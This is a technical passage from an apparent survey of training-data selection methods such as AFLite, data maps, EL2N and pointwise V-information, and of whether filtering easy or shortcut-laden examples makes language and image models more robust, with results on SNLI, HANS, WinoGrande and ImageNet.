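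Both hard-to-learn examples have the wrong label, which is common in that region of the map. The ambiguous examples have defensible labels that take some thought. The woman could be wearing a red dress under her apron, and the dog question depends on knowing that many dogs dislike baths. But Swayamdipta and colleagues also show other ambiguous examples whose labels they consider wrong.

Most of SNLI is easy-to-learn for RoBERTa-large. WinoGrande has a similar map, but its hard-to-learn region is much sparser, perhaps because crowd workers had checked its labels.

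The regions have no fixed borders. To choose training data, Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples by one of the measures and took the top third. In *FTFT*, Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023) call the third of examples with the highest variability ambiguous, the third with the lowest confidence hard-to-learn, and the rest easy. Under this rule an example can be both ambiguous and hard-to-learn, for instance if the probability the model assigns to its correct label rises slowly from 0.05 to 0.60. If the two groups don't overlap, about a third of the dataset is easy, and if they coincide, two thirds of it is. The share of a dataset that counts as easy therefore depends partly on the cutoff.

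Like AFLite's score, a training-dynamics map can't distinguish examples that are easy because they contain a shortcut from examples that are easy because they are simple. A model could label the pair about the girl with the rock correctly by understanding both sentences or by noticing that they share no important words. Finding which examples in the easy region contain a shortcut requires another test, such as a partial-input baseline.

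### Scoring examples that the model trains on

AFLite scores each example with simple classifiers trained on other examples. A training-dynamics map uses the full model, which trains on the example itself once per epoch. The probability the model assigns to the example's label can therefore rise either because the model has learned a rule that covers the example or because it has memorised the example.

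Suppose an SNLI pair is a clear contradiction that a crowd worker labelled as entailment. AFLite's classifiers were trained on thousands of correctly labelled pairs, so they will mostly predict contradiction, and the pair's predictability score will be close to zero. RoBERTa-large will probably also give the wrong label a low probability after the first epoch. But it trains on that label in every epoch and is large enough to memorise it, so the probability may reach 0.9 by the end of training. The pair would then have high variability and count as ambiguous.

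A model's predictions at the end of training contain much less information about which examples are difficult than its predictions over the whole of training, because a model that has memorised nearly all of its training data has a low loss on almost every example. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared several difficulty scores on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and found that most ranked the images similarly. However, the training loss of a single network after 180 epochs no longer correlated with the other scores.

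The methods also differ in which examples count as easy. AFLite's linear classifiers use fixed embeddings, while the full model can change its embeddings during training, so an example can be easy for the full model even if the linear classifiers can't predict its label. AFLite also recomputes its scores after each deletion, whereas a map describes the complete dataset and is out of date once a researcher deletes some of the data.

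To investigate what the two axes measure, Swayamdipta and colleagues used SNLI's development set, where several people had labelled each example. They compared each example's position on the map with how often its annotators agreed. Higher confidence went with more agreement. Given an example's confidence, its variability added little information about agreement.

Dataset Cartography interprets variability as the model's own uncertainty. As a check, it also estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a trained network and measuring how much its predictions change. The correlation between this estimate and variability was only about 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The two are related, but variability clearly also reflects other things, such as how late the model learned the example.

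### How stable the positions are

The random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters, and it differs between training runs of the same model. With five seeds on WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found average correlations of 0.75 or higher between runs for both confidence and variability, which they call fairly stable. A correlation of 0.75 means the scores from one run account for about 56% of the variation in the scores from another. That is enough to distinguish A from C, but an example near a cutoff may change region with the seed.

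Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, measured how often CIFAR-10 images switch between easy and hard when training is repeated. They trained the same small image network 40 times and computed a range of difficulty scores. When they averaged a score over five runs and split the images into an easier and a harder half, a second set of five runs put 5% to 20% of the images in the other half, depending on the score. Scores generally varied more for difficult images than for easy ones. Language models may behave differently, but a standard data map comes from only one run, so researchers who use it to choose individual examples should expect a fair number of arbitrary choices.

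On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that variability from shortened training runs correlated well with variability from runs that continued until the model converged. Researchers who only want a map can therefore stop training early, although the published maps come from full runs.

Changing the architecture has a larger effect. Maps from BERT-large look much like those from RoBERTa-large, but the same example can be in a different region. Kwok and colleagues found that most images had scores that depended on the model. For most types of score, the values for the eight most sensitive images were enough to identify without error which of two network designs had produced them.

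More recently, Lago and colleagues compared RoBERTa's map with maps from BERT, a smaller version of BERT, and an encoder built from Llama-3.1-8B, using movie reviews that annotators had graded from very negative to very positive. Most differences in confidence and variability were small. But when a language model had written the reviews, examples with higher confidence under another encoder than under RoBERTa tended to have lower variability, and vice versa. Lago and colleagues conclude that some synthetic examples suit particular architectures. How easy an example is to learn therefore depends partly on the model, which may matter more as language models write more of the training data.

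### Forgetting events, EL2N and pointwise V-information

Data maps are one of several ways to score an example's difficulty. An older method counts how often the network's prediction for an example changes from correct to wrong. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) call each such change a forgetting event in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*. Checking every example after every update would take too much computation, so they check an example only when they train on it. When they sort a dataset, they treat examples that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often.

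Example B has two forgetting events, when its probability falls from 0.85 to 0.35 and from 0.90 to 0.40. If the same six probabilities had come in rising order, it would have none. Counting forgetting events therefore distinguishes these two histories, which have the same variability. But the count is coarse, because an example can have at most three forgetting events in six epochs, and a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as much as one from 0.99 to 0.01.

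The count of forgetting events is more informative in image classification, where networks may train for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues found that 31% of the images were unforgettable in all five of their runs: the network never got them wrong after first learning them. The counts from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.89.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) introduces EL2N, a score that needs only the first few epochs of training. EL2N is the length of the error vector, which is the model's predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. B's prediction after the first epoch is (0.20, 0.80) and the correct answer is (1, 0), so the error is (−0.80, 0.80) and its length is 1.13. After the second epoch, the length falls to 0.21.

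With two classes, this length always equals 1.41 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the label. EL2N is then confidence reversed and rescaled, except that it averages over training runs at one early epoch instead of over the epochs of one run. B shows why the averaging matters, since in a single run it looks difficult after one epoch and easy after two. Paul and colleagues averaged over ten runs and found that scores from a single network worked less well. EL2N has no counterpart to variability, so a high score doesn't distinguish an example the model will soon learn from one it never will.

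Paul and colleagues also proposed GraNd, which measures how strongly an example would change the network's parameters. They first reported that GraNd worked even before training began, but a software bug had caused this result, and they later withdrew it. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed most of the other findings.

Pointwise V-information combines features of the map and AFLite. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tune the same pretrained model twice, once on normal examples and once with the text removed, so that the second copy can learn only how common each label is. They then compare the two on a held-out example:

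pointwise V-information = log₂(probability of the label given the text) − log₂(probability of the label without the text)

The result is how much information about the label, in bits, the model can get from the text. On SNLI, where each label has a probability of about 1/3 without the text, an example scores 1.43 bits if the model gives its label a probability of 0.90. The highest possible score is 1.58. If the probability is only 0.05, the score is −2.74, and a negative score means that the model considers the label less likely with the text than without it. As in AFLite, the model has not trained on the example it scores, but it is a full model rather than a linear classifier.

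The score can also be computed from part of the input, which helps researchers find shortcuts. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that BERT got an average of 1.06 to 1.31 bits from complete SNLI examples, depending on the label, and 0.55 to 0.59 bits from hypotheses alone. A researcher can compare the two scores for one example to see how much of the answer the model can get without the premise, which a data map doesn't show.

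On SNLI, the scores correlated above 0.85 between seeds and above 0.80 between models. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correlations between models were only 0.40 to 0.65. Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to CoLA containing less information that the models can use, which makes the scores noisier. They also found that average scores differ clearly between the three regions of a data map, so the two methods broadly agree.

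Kwok and colleagues compared ten scores on CIFAR-10, including forgetting events and EL2N, and found that a single underlying dimension accounted for about 85% of the variation among them. If that also holds for text, researchers could often replace one score with another that takes less compute. Variability may be an exception, since it was not among the ten scores and Kwok and colleagues say its relation to the other dimensions is unclear.

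### Small proxy models and large language models

Making a data map requires training the full model once to choose the data for training it again. Du and colleagues tested whether a smaller model could produce the map instead, using the small version of DeBERTaV3 to choose MultiNLI training data for the large version. Training the small version took 14% as much computation as training the large one. The ambiguous third of the examples overlapped almost as much between models of different sizes as between models of the same size trained with different seeds. The large model performed about as well when trained on the small model's selection as when trained on its own.

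But the proxy can be too weak. When Du and colleagues used TinyBERT or the small version of ELECTRA as the proxy, both of which had much lower accuracy on MultiNLI, the large model did clearly worse on out-of-distribution tests. Variability measures how much the probability of the correct label changes across epochs, so it is high for examples the model is still learning. A capable model learns the simple examples by the end of the first epoch and the difficult ones gradually, so the difficult ones have high variability. A weak model is still learning the simple examples in later epochs and never learns the difficult ones, so the third of the data it marks as "ambiguous" contains many examples that are easy for a better model.

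The probabilities from each epoch support this explanation. With the two weak proxies, probabilities for the 10% of examples with the lowest confidence stayed near zero throughout training, while the typical probability for the rest rose slowly. With two stronger models, probabilities for the lowest 10% rose, and those for the rest were high from the start.

This suggests a way to check a proxy model without training the large model, by measuring the share of examples the proxy classes as easy. If half of the dataset counts as ambiguous and half as hard-to-learn, that share can reach its maximum of 50% only when the two groups coincide. It was 47% with DeBERTaV3-Base and less than 20% with TinyBERT. Du and colleagues consider a low share a warning sign, but they say that a reliable rule for choosing a proxy needs more controlled experiments.

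All these experiments used classification tasks and models far smaller than current language models. Lago and colleagues describe 2024 work by Mekala and others that used the learning speed of small models to help filter training data for larger language models. They also note that the evidence from Du's group covers only human-written data and models of about DeBERTa's size. Since their own maps of synthetic data depended more on the architecture, a small proxy may be less reliable for such data.

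Another problem is that fine-tuning a large language model often takes only one to three epochs. After one epoch, each example has a single probability, so its variability is zero. After two, variability is half the difference between the two probabilities, which can't distinguish a lasting improvement from a random fluctuation. Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest recording probabilities every few steps instead, and leaving out the first steps, when training is still unstable. This gives more measurements but adds noise during the first epoch. Halfway through that epoch, the model has trained on only half of the examples, so an example's probability depends partly on its place in the random order. Averaging over several short runs, as EL2N does, would reduce this noise but requires more training.

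When a model writes text, researchers have no single label whose probability they can record. For tasks such as marking the part of speech of each word, Lago and colleagues average the probabilities of the correct labels over the sentence. One could do the same for the words of a written answer, but their tweets suggest that averaging many probabilities hides fluctuations in each of them.

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, researchers can instead have the model answer each problem many times and count the correct answers. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tested how reliable the resulting difficulty labels are. With 32 sampled responses per problem, the groups of problems from two separately trained models had an overlap of 0.75, where 1 means identical groups. When the same model answered the problems a second time, the overlap was only 0.80. About 81% of the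 apparent disagreement between training runs therefore came from sampling too few answers. With 128 responses, the share was still about 74%, but that figure comes from one pair of models.

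## Whether models trained on filtered data are more robust

If filtering training data with AFLite or data maps makes models more robust, those models should do better on out-of-distribution data. Doing better than a control trained on a random subset shows only that the filter picked better examples than chance. Beating a model trained on the full dataset is harder, because that model has also learned whatever was useful in the deleted examples.

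*Advancement or Acceleration* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for large language models, draws a related distinction between two benefits of data selection. Selection can produce a better model than training could otherwise reach (advancement), or an equally good model sooner (acceleration). A gain over a random subset of the same size could be either. A gain over the full dataset is better evidence of advancement, provided that the model trained on the full dataset was trained for long enough. In the paper's mathematical model of data selection, the selection rule uses information about the target task and mostly removes examples whose labels conflict with that task. AFLite and data maps don't have this information. They select by difficulty, so they help only if the difficult examples are also the ones a model must learn from to do well on other tests.

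### AFLite on SNLI

Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on all 550,000 SNLI examples, on the 182,000 that AFLite kept, and on a random 182,000. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and ran the models on other test sets without further training.

One of these was HANS, which has three parts. In the lexical overlap part, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. In the subsequence part, the hypothesis is a run of consecutive words from the premise, such as "The lawyer laughed" from "The judge near the lawyer laughed". In the constituent part, it is a complete clause or phrase from the premise, such as "The judge slept" from "If the judge slept, the lawyer left". The researchers used only the cases where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise.

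They also used NLI Diagnostics, a set of handwritten examples grouped by the kind of knowledge or reasoning they require, and a collection of stress tests. The stress tests cover word meaning and similar skills (competence), irrelevant additions (distraction) and typos (noise). The table gives accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the five runs:

| Test | Full data | Random subset | AFLite subset |
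|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS, subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| HANS, constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| NLI Diagnostics, knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Stress test, competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 68.4 ± 3.0 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
| Stress test, noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

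On HANS, models trained on the AFLite subset beat those trained on the random subset by 25 to 38 points and those trained on the full data by 6 to 18. HANS is large, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. With five runs, the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √5. The gain of 18.1 points over the full data on the subsequence part is about six standard errors, far too large to be luck. The gain of 16.8 points on the constituent part is only about 2.2 standard errors because the filtered models varied so much, which is suggestive, but five runs are too few to settle it. On both parts, the filtered models still scored below the 50% expected by chance.

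The gains may come from models answering "entailment" less often rather than reasoning better. Le Bras and colleagues reported results only for the HANS cases where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. "Neutral" and "contradiction" both count as correct in these cases, so a model that never answered "entailment" would score 100%. AFLite changes the mix of labels in the training data, which may make a model trained on the filtered data less likely to answer "entailment". Accuracy on the HANS cases where the hypothesis does follow would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

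Results on NLI Diagnostics give some support to this explanation. One of its categories is predicate-argument structure, or who does what to whom, and many of the lexical overlap examples in HANS also depend on this. A model that had learned to track it should have improved on both tests, but accuracy on this category fell from 72.6% with the full data to 69.9% with the filtered data. The standard deviations are 1.3 and 0.9 points, so the loss is probably real. It is an exception to Le Bras and colleagues' conclusion that the filtered models match or exceed the full one up to standard deviation.

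The other differences from the full data are small. The filtered models gained 0.9 points on logic and 0.8 on lexical semantics, and lost 1.5 on the distraction stress test. On the knowledge category, the random subset did better than both the filtered subset and the full data. On the competence test, AFLite's advantage is 10.7 points over the random subset but only 1.2 over the full data. Both comparisons are necessary because they show that AFLite's choice of examples mostly made up for the harm of training on fewer of them.

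Switching to a more varied training set can apparently give most of the benefit that filtering gives on HANS, which tests whether a model resists the word-overlap shortcut. Averaged over the three parts of HANS, models scored 46.1% when trained on full SNLI and 59.6% when trained on filtered SNLI. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) trained RoBERTa-large on all of MultiNLI, without filtering, and got 56.5% on the HANS cases where the hypothesis does not follow. The two experiments used different training settings, so the three-point gap between 59.6% and 56.5% means little.

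Le Bras and colleagues also tested models on Adversarial NLI, for which people wrote hypotheses meant to fool a model, in three increasingly difficult rounds. They trained RoBERTa-large on full or filtered SNLI and then on each round's own training data. Filtering raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% in round 1, from 48.3% to 49.1% in round 2 and from 50.1% to 52.8% in round 3. Because of the additional training, this experiment measures whether filtered SNLI prepares a model better for another dataset, which is a weaker out-of-distribution test.

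The researchers did not repeat the Adversarial NLI runs with other seeds or include a random subset. Round 3 has 1,200 test questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. A 2.7-point difference between two models could therefore be luck. The 6.6-point difference in round 1 is harder to dismiss as luck, but it comes from a single pair of training runs, and the HANS results show how much such runs can differ.

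### AFLite on ImageNet

Image models trained on filtered data did not outperform those trained on the full data. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut ImageNet, a dataset of categorized photographs, to 40% of its size. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusual photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. The larger of their two networks, EfficientNet-B7, scored 20.6% with the full training data, 8.5% with a random 40% and 10.4% with the filtered 40%. The smaller one, EfficientNet-B5, scored 16.5%, 5.9% and 7.2%, respectively.

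For the larger network, using only 40% of the data therefore lowered the score by 12.1 points, and choosing those examples with AFLite recovered 1.9 of those points. A researcher who could train on only 40% of ImageNet would do slightly better with AFLite's selection, but anyone who could use the full dataset would do better with all of it.

Le Bras and colleagues attribute the difference from the language results to RoBERTa's pretraining, which meant it needed fewer SNLI examples. The image networks had to learn everything from ImageNet. ImageNet also has many classes with uneven numbers of images, which makes it harder to find a small subset that covers the task.

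### Training on a third of the data with data maps

Swayamdipta and colleagues used their data maps to select the most ambiguous third of a dataset and the hardest-to-learn third, then trained RoBERTa-large on each, and on a random third for comparison. They chose the learning rate separately for each subset rather than reusing settings meant for the full dataset.

Each training set came with an independent test. For WinoGrande this was the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), the older and much smaller set of pronoun puzzles that WinoGrande imitates. For QNLI it was Adversarial SQuAD, which adds misleading sentences to the passages in which a model has to find an answer. For SNLI and MultiNLI it was NLI Diagnostics. Accuracies are in percent:

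| Trained on | Tested on | Full data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | WSC | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| QNLI | Adversarial SQuAD | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| SNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI | NLI Diagnostics | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

Models trained on the ambiguous third score 2.0 to 5.6 points higher than those trained on the random third and 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than those trained on the full data. This improvement over the full data in all four rows is a stronger result than AFLite achieved outside HANS. Models trained on the hard-to-learn third also score at least slightly higher than the full-data models in every row.

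On WinoGrande, Swayamdipta and colleagues compared these selections with several others of the same size, including AFLite's, which scored 86.6% on WSC. The third of the data with the highest confidence scored 83.9%, which was the second-lowest result and below that of a random third. The order fits the idea that difficult examples teach a model more, although the gaps between neighbouring selections are small.

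### How many questions the gains amount to

WSC has 424 items, so one percentage point of accuracy is about four items. Models trained on the ambiguous third answer about seven more items correctly than models trained on the full data. Models trained on the AFLite subset answer four more correctly than those trained on a random third, and two or three more than those trained on the full data.

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is:

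√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For an accuracy of 86% on 424 items, that is 1.7 points. The next table compares the standard error with the gain of the ambiguous third over the full data:

| Training set and test | Test items | Standard error, in points | Gain, in points | Gain, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, WSC | 424 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 7 |
| QNLI, Adversarial SQuAD | 5,324 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 117 |
| SNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 1,105 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 19 |
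| MultiNLI, NLI Diagnostics | 1,105 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 21 |

This somewhat overstates the uncertainty of a comparison, because both models answer the same items and only those on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose the two models disagree on 42 of the WSC items, or 10%. If they were equally good, each would be right on about half of these, and the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of √42, or 6.5 items. A lead of seven could then easily be due to chance. It would be convincing only if the models disagreed on about a dozen items or fewer.

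The WSC scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of at most 0.6 points for the ambiguous third and the full data. These small deviations can make the difference between the two look more certain than it is, because all the runs answered the same 424 items. They measure how much the score varies with the seed, but not how much it would vary with different items.

The result on Adversarial SQuAD is much stronger. The gain of 2.2 points is about three standard errors, even if we treat the two models' scores as independent, and the gain over the random third is 5.6 points. Several sentences can go with the same question, so the items may overlap and the effective test size could be smaller than 5,324. Even so, this is the best evidence in the 2020 experiments that training on less data can make a model more robust.

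The two NLI results are weaker evidence than they appear in the table, because Swayamdipta and colleagues reported the best of three runs for SNLI and MultiNLI instead of the average. Both results also use the same 1,105 test items, so the MultiNLI result is only partly independent of the SNLI one. None of the three small gains is convincing on its own. But all four results are in the same direction, and the researchers predicted before the experiments that ambiguous and hard-to-learn examples would be the most informative, so a small real benefit over the full data is more likely than luck.

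### Repeating ambiguous examples

If ambiguous examples are especially useful, a researcher could also train on them more often while keeping the rest. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023) tested this in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, using DeBERTa-large on six datasets. They included the 25% of examples with the highest variability three times each and all other examples once.

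This makes the dataset 1.5 times as large, but the number of training steps stays the same, so the model makes about 3.3 passes through the data instead of the usual five. It trains on each ambiguous example about ten times and on each of the others about 3.3 times, whereas a normal model trains on every example five times.

They also measured variability by training five fresh copies of the model for one epoch each, instead of following one model over five epochs. They recorded the probability each copy gave to an example's label when the example came up. The copy had not yet trained on that example, so memorisation could not raise that probability. As with any measurement during the first epoch, though, part of the variability reflects the random order of the examples.

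Averaged over the tasks, this method improved accuracy by 0.35 points in-distribution and 0.95 points out-of-distribution, compared with normal training on the full data. The out-of-distribution tests used the other datasets of the same kind, such as Adversarial NLI for a model trained on SNLI. The method did better in all 14 comparisons, although the smallest gain was 0.02 points.

Sar-Shalom and Schwartz calculate that the probability of winning all 14 comparisons would be 0.00006 if each were a coin flip. That assumes the comparisons are independent, but they come from only six training sets, and a model that is slightly better on one test tends to be better on the next. If each training set counts once, the probability is 1 in 64, or about 0.016. Sar-Shalom and Schwartz also tried nine combinations of how many examples to repeat and how often, and about 85% of the results were improvements,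 so the benefit does not depend on one particular setting.

Some of the individual results deserve less weight. Models trained on SNLI scored 32.2% on Adversarial NLI before the change and 32.9% after it, but random guessing would score 33%. Models trained on HellaSwag scored only 42.7% on HellaSwag itself, while models trained on another dataset, αNLI, scored 68.7% on it, which suggests a problem with the training runs. Without the two out-of-distribution results for models trained on HellaSwag, the average gain falls from 0.95 to about 0.74 points.

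The experiment has no equivalent of the random-subset control. Repeating a random 25% of the examples three times would have shown how much of the gain comes from choosing ambiguous examples and how much from the changed training schedule.

As a baseline, Sar-Shalom and Schwartz also applied the original data-map method to a newer model than RoBERTa, training it only on the most ambiguous third of the data. This beat training on the full data on six of the eight out-of-distribution tests, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, and tied on one. On the remaining test, where models trained on Adversarial NLI labeled SNLI, it scored 3.4 points lower. The average gain was about 0.6 points, so deleting the other two thirds gave smaller and less consistent gains than keeping them and repeating the ambiguous examples. On BoolQ, a small dataset of yes/no questions, training on a third of the data reduced in-distribution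 accuracy from 87.0% to 63.8%.

The benefits were smaller when data selected with one model was used to train another. ELECTRA improved in nine of 14 comparisons when the data was selected using DeBERTa's variability scores. If each comparison were a coin flip, at least nine would show an improvement about 21% of the time.

Du and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained DeBERTaV3-Large on the third of the data that the maps marked as ambiguous. For natural language inference, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on Adversarial NLI. For hate speech detection, they trained on Reddit posts and tested on DynaHate, which people wrote to mislead such detectors. Out-of-distribution accuracy was comparable to that with the full data or better, but in-distribution accuracy was lower. They had tuned the training settings for the full data, which if anything disadvantaged the selected examples.

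Du and colleagues also compared shorter and longer training runs on hate speech. After short training, the models trained on selected examples did better than those trained on the full data, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution. After longer training, the full-data models did better in-distribution, but the models trained on selected examples kept their out-of-distribution advantage on DynaHate. In the terms of *Advancement or Acceleration*, selection accelerated learning of the original task, while the lasting advantage on DynaHate looks more like advancement.

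### What happens when the counterexamples are missing

Reif and Schwartz argue that filtering is the wrong way to develop robust models. In their view, researchers will never find every shortcut, so filtered datasets still contain subtle ones that are harder to notice and study. They propose amplifying the shortcuts in the training data, then testing on examples where the shortcuts fail. A model that still does well must have learned something more general. They intend this as a test of models and training methods, and say that nobody should collect biased data on purpose.

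Their experiment is close to the reverse of AFLite. In their most effective version, they used a model's embeddings to group similar examples into ten clusters and found the most common label in each cluster. They treated examples with any other label as counterexamples. For instance, if most pairs in a cluster have high word overlap and the label entailment, a pair in that cluster with the label contradiction breaks the pattern. They removed the counterexamples from the training data, which left 79% of MultiNLI, and compared this subset with a random 79%.

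Removing the counterexamples from the training data made little difference on MultiNLI's ordinary test set. Accuracy was 90.3% with the random subset and 88.4% without counterexamples, averaged over the three ways of finding them. But on test examples that broke the patterns of their clusters, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 50.5%. It fell from 71.8% to 31.3% on QQP, a dataset of duplicate questions, and from 44.2% to 12.3% on Adversarial NLI, even though people had written that dataset to resist shortcuts.

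These tests used the same clustering that had selected the training data, so a large drop is not surprising. On HANS, an independent test, a model trained on a random 79% of MultiNLI scored 55.7% on the cases where the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, and the model trained without counterexamples scored 2.9%. Removing the counterexamples, about a fifth of the training data, had made the model rely almost completely on word overlap.

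This is good evidence for the idea behind filtering, that the mix of examples determines how much a model relies on a shortcut. But filtering the amplified training sets barely helped. When Reif and Schwartz used data maps to keep only the most ambiguous third, accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 50.5% to 51.4% on MultiNLI and from 31.3% to 32.5% on QQP, compared with 71.9% and 73.5% for the full data. Another method, which gives less weight to examples that a biased model finds easy, helped just as little. Filtering can make counterexamples more common only if the dataset contains some, and without them, deleting easy examples does not force a model to learn the task.

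Adding counterexamples back worked much better. When Reif and Schwartz restored 20% of them, the models recovered about half of the accuracy they had lost. On MultiNLI, these counterexamples make up only about 5% of the resulting training set. Restoring more raised accuracy slowly, and even with 70% restored, it remained below that of models trained on the full data.

The same curve may explain why filtering brings such modest gains over the full data. AFLite cut SNLI to a third of its size, so even keeping every counterexample would only have tripled their share. If SNLI already has enough counterexamples for a model to learn the most important lessons from them, tripling their share would add relatively little. The large gains on HANS would then be an exception, perhaps because SNLI has few examples that break the word-overlap rule. Nobody has counted the counterexamples that AFLite keeps,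 so this is a guess.

In all of these language experiments, researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa or similar models on one labelled dataset at a time, and the main results from 2020 are for RoBERTa-large. Current language models can often do such tasks without fine-tuning, using instructions and a few examples in the prompt. Reif and Schwartz expect small changes in the mix of examples to matter less in that case, although they cite work that found dataset biases can still affect the answers.

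## What is lost when easy examples are removed

Deleting two thirds of a training set can have little effect on accuracy. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous third of WinoGrande, it reached 78.7% in-distribution accuracy, compared with 79.7% when trained on all 40,000 examples. On SNLI and QNLI, accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 points. With stricter selection, however, the model can fail to learn anything from the remaining examples.

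### Training without easy examples

*Dataset Cartography* trained a model on smaller and smaller subsets of WinoGrande, keeping only the examples with the highest variability. With the top 50%, 33% or 25%, the model trained normally. With the top 17%, about 6,800 examples, it did no better than guessing. Restarting with other random seeds did not help, and smaller subsets failed too.

RoBERTa-large learned something from a random 5% of WinoGrande, about 2,000 examples, but nothing from 6,800 ambiguous ones, so size alone can't explain the failure. Random subsets worked at every size except the smallest, 1%.

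When the researchers replaced a tenth of the 17% subset, about 680 puzzles, with easy-to-learn ones, the model learned again. On WinoGrande's own validation set, it beat a model trained on a random subset of the same size, though replacing many more examples lowered accuracy. On the out-of-distribution test, the mixed subsets only matched the random one or did worse, so ambiguous examples no longer gave a robustness advantage at this size.

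Swayamdipta and colleagues note that large pretrained models often fail to train on small datasets, but they don't explain why easy examples prevent this failure. One plausible reason is that easy examples all move the model's parameters in a similar direction early in training, while ambiguous ones move them in conflicting directions. The experiment used one model and one dataset, so the threshold between 17% and 25% may be quite different for others.

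### When to keep easy examples and when to keep hard ones

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically how the best choice of examples to keep depends on the amount of data. It analyses perceptrons, very simple classifiers that multiply each of N input numbers by a weight, add up the results and output the sign. One perceptron, the teacher, has fixed weights T and labels each random input x as y = sign(T · x). Another, the student, has to learn the same rule from P labelled examples.

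The difficulty of an example is its margin:

margin = y × (T · x)

An example with a large margin is easy because it is far from the boundary between the teacher's two classes. Sorscher and colleagues kept a fraction f of the examples, trained the student on those and calculated its error on new inputs. The best examples to keep depend on P/N, the number of examples per weight. When this ratio is large, keeping the hardest examples gives a lower error than keeping a random selection. When it is small, keeping the hardest gives a higher error than a random selection, and it is better to keep the easiest.

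The geometry helps explain this. Easy examples lie far along the direction of the teacher's weights, so a few are enough to show roughly where that direction is. Examples near the boundary are almost perpendicular to it, so a student learns little from their labels until it has a rough estimate of the direction. They are then the most useful examples for correcting that estimate.

Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained an image network, ResNet18, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by EL2N. They suggest that Toneva's and Paul's groups missed it because they started from large datasets.

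The failure on WinoGrande resembles this result but doesn't confirm it. The rule concerns the size of the dataset before selection, which stayed at 40,000 examples throughout. The rule also predicts a higher error than training on random examples would give, whereas RoBERTa-large failed to learn at all.

Pretraining changes how much data a model needs. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on a large image collection, and with 10% of CIFAR-10 it matched or exceeded the accuracy it reached with the whole dataset. When they trained networks from scratch on ImageNet, they had to keep about 80% of the images to match the accuracy from the full dataset, even with the best ways of ranking images. AFLite kept 40%, which may help explain its poor results on ImageNet.

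Errors in the ranking also limit how much data a researcher can usefully delete. In practice nobody has the teacher's weights, so the margins come from a briefly trained student. If the student's weights are 10 degrees off the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the examples brings no further improvement, even with unlimited data. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. The examples that look hard to an inaccurate model are close to that model's boundary, which may be far from the real one. Any filter that uses a model to judge difficulty, including AFLite and data maps, could have this problem.

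### Two reasons why an example is easy

In the perceptron experiment, easy examples are clear cases of the real rule. In a dataset with shortcuts, an example can also be easy because a shortcut predicts its label. Neither AFLite's predictability score nor a data map can distinguish these two kinds of easy example. Deleting the first kind leaves less support for the rule in the training data, while deleting the second leaves less support for the shortcut.

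Le Bras and colleagues show an SNLI example that AFLite removed, with the premise "The dog is catching a treat" and the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat", labelled contradiction. Read literally, the sentences don't contradict each other, so a model that reasoned correctly would get the label wrong. Classifiers get it right, probably because cats and negations are both common in SNLI's contradictions, and AFLite is meant to remove examples that can be solved from such patterns.

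In another removed example, a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." In a third, a little girl with a hat sits in the sand, and the hypothesis is "The girl is wearing a hat." Both entailments are correct, and both illustrate one of the most basic rules of the task, that a description remains true when you leave out some of its details.

But shortcuts also predict these labels. "A man smiles" is short, like many entailed hypotheses in SNLI, and all of its words appear in the premise. A classifier could get the same score by using the sentence's length, its word overlap with the premise, or its meaning. Many examples are probably both shortcut examples and plain ones, so they can't be sorted into one group or the other.

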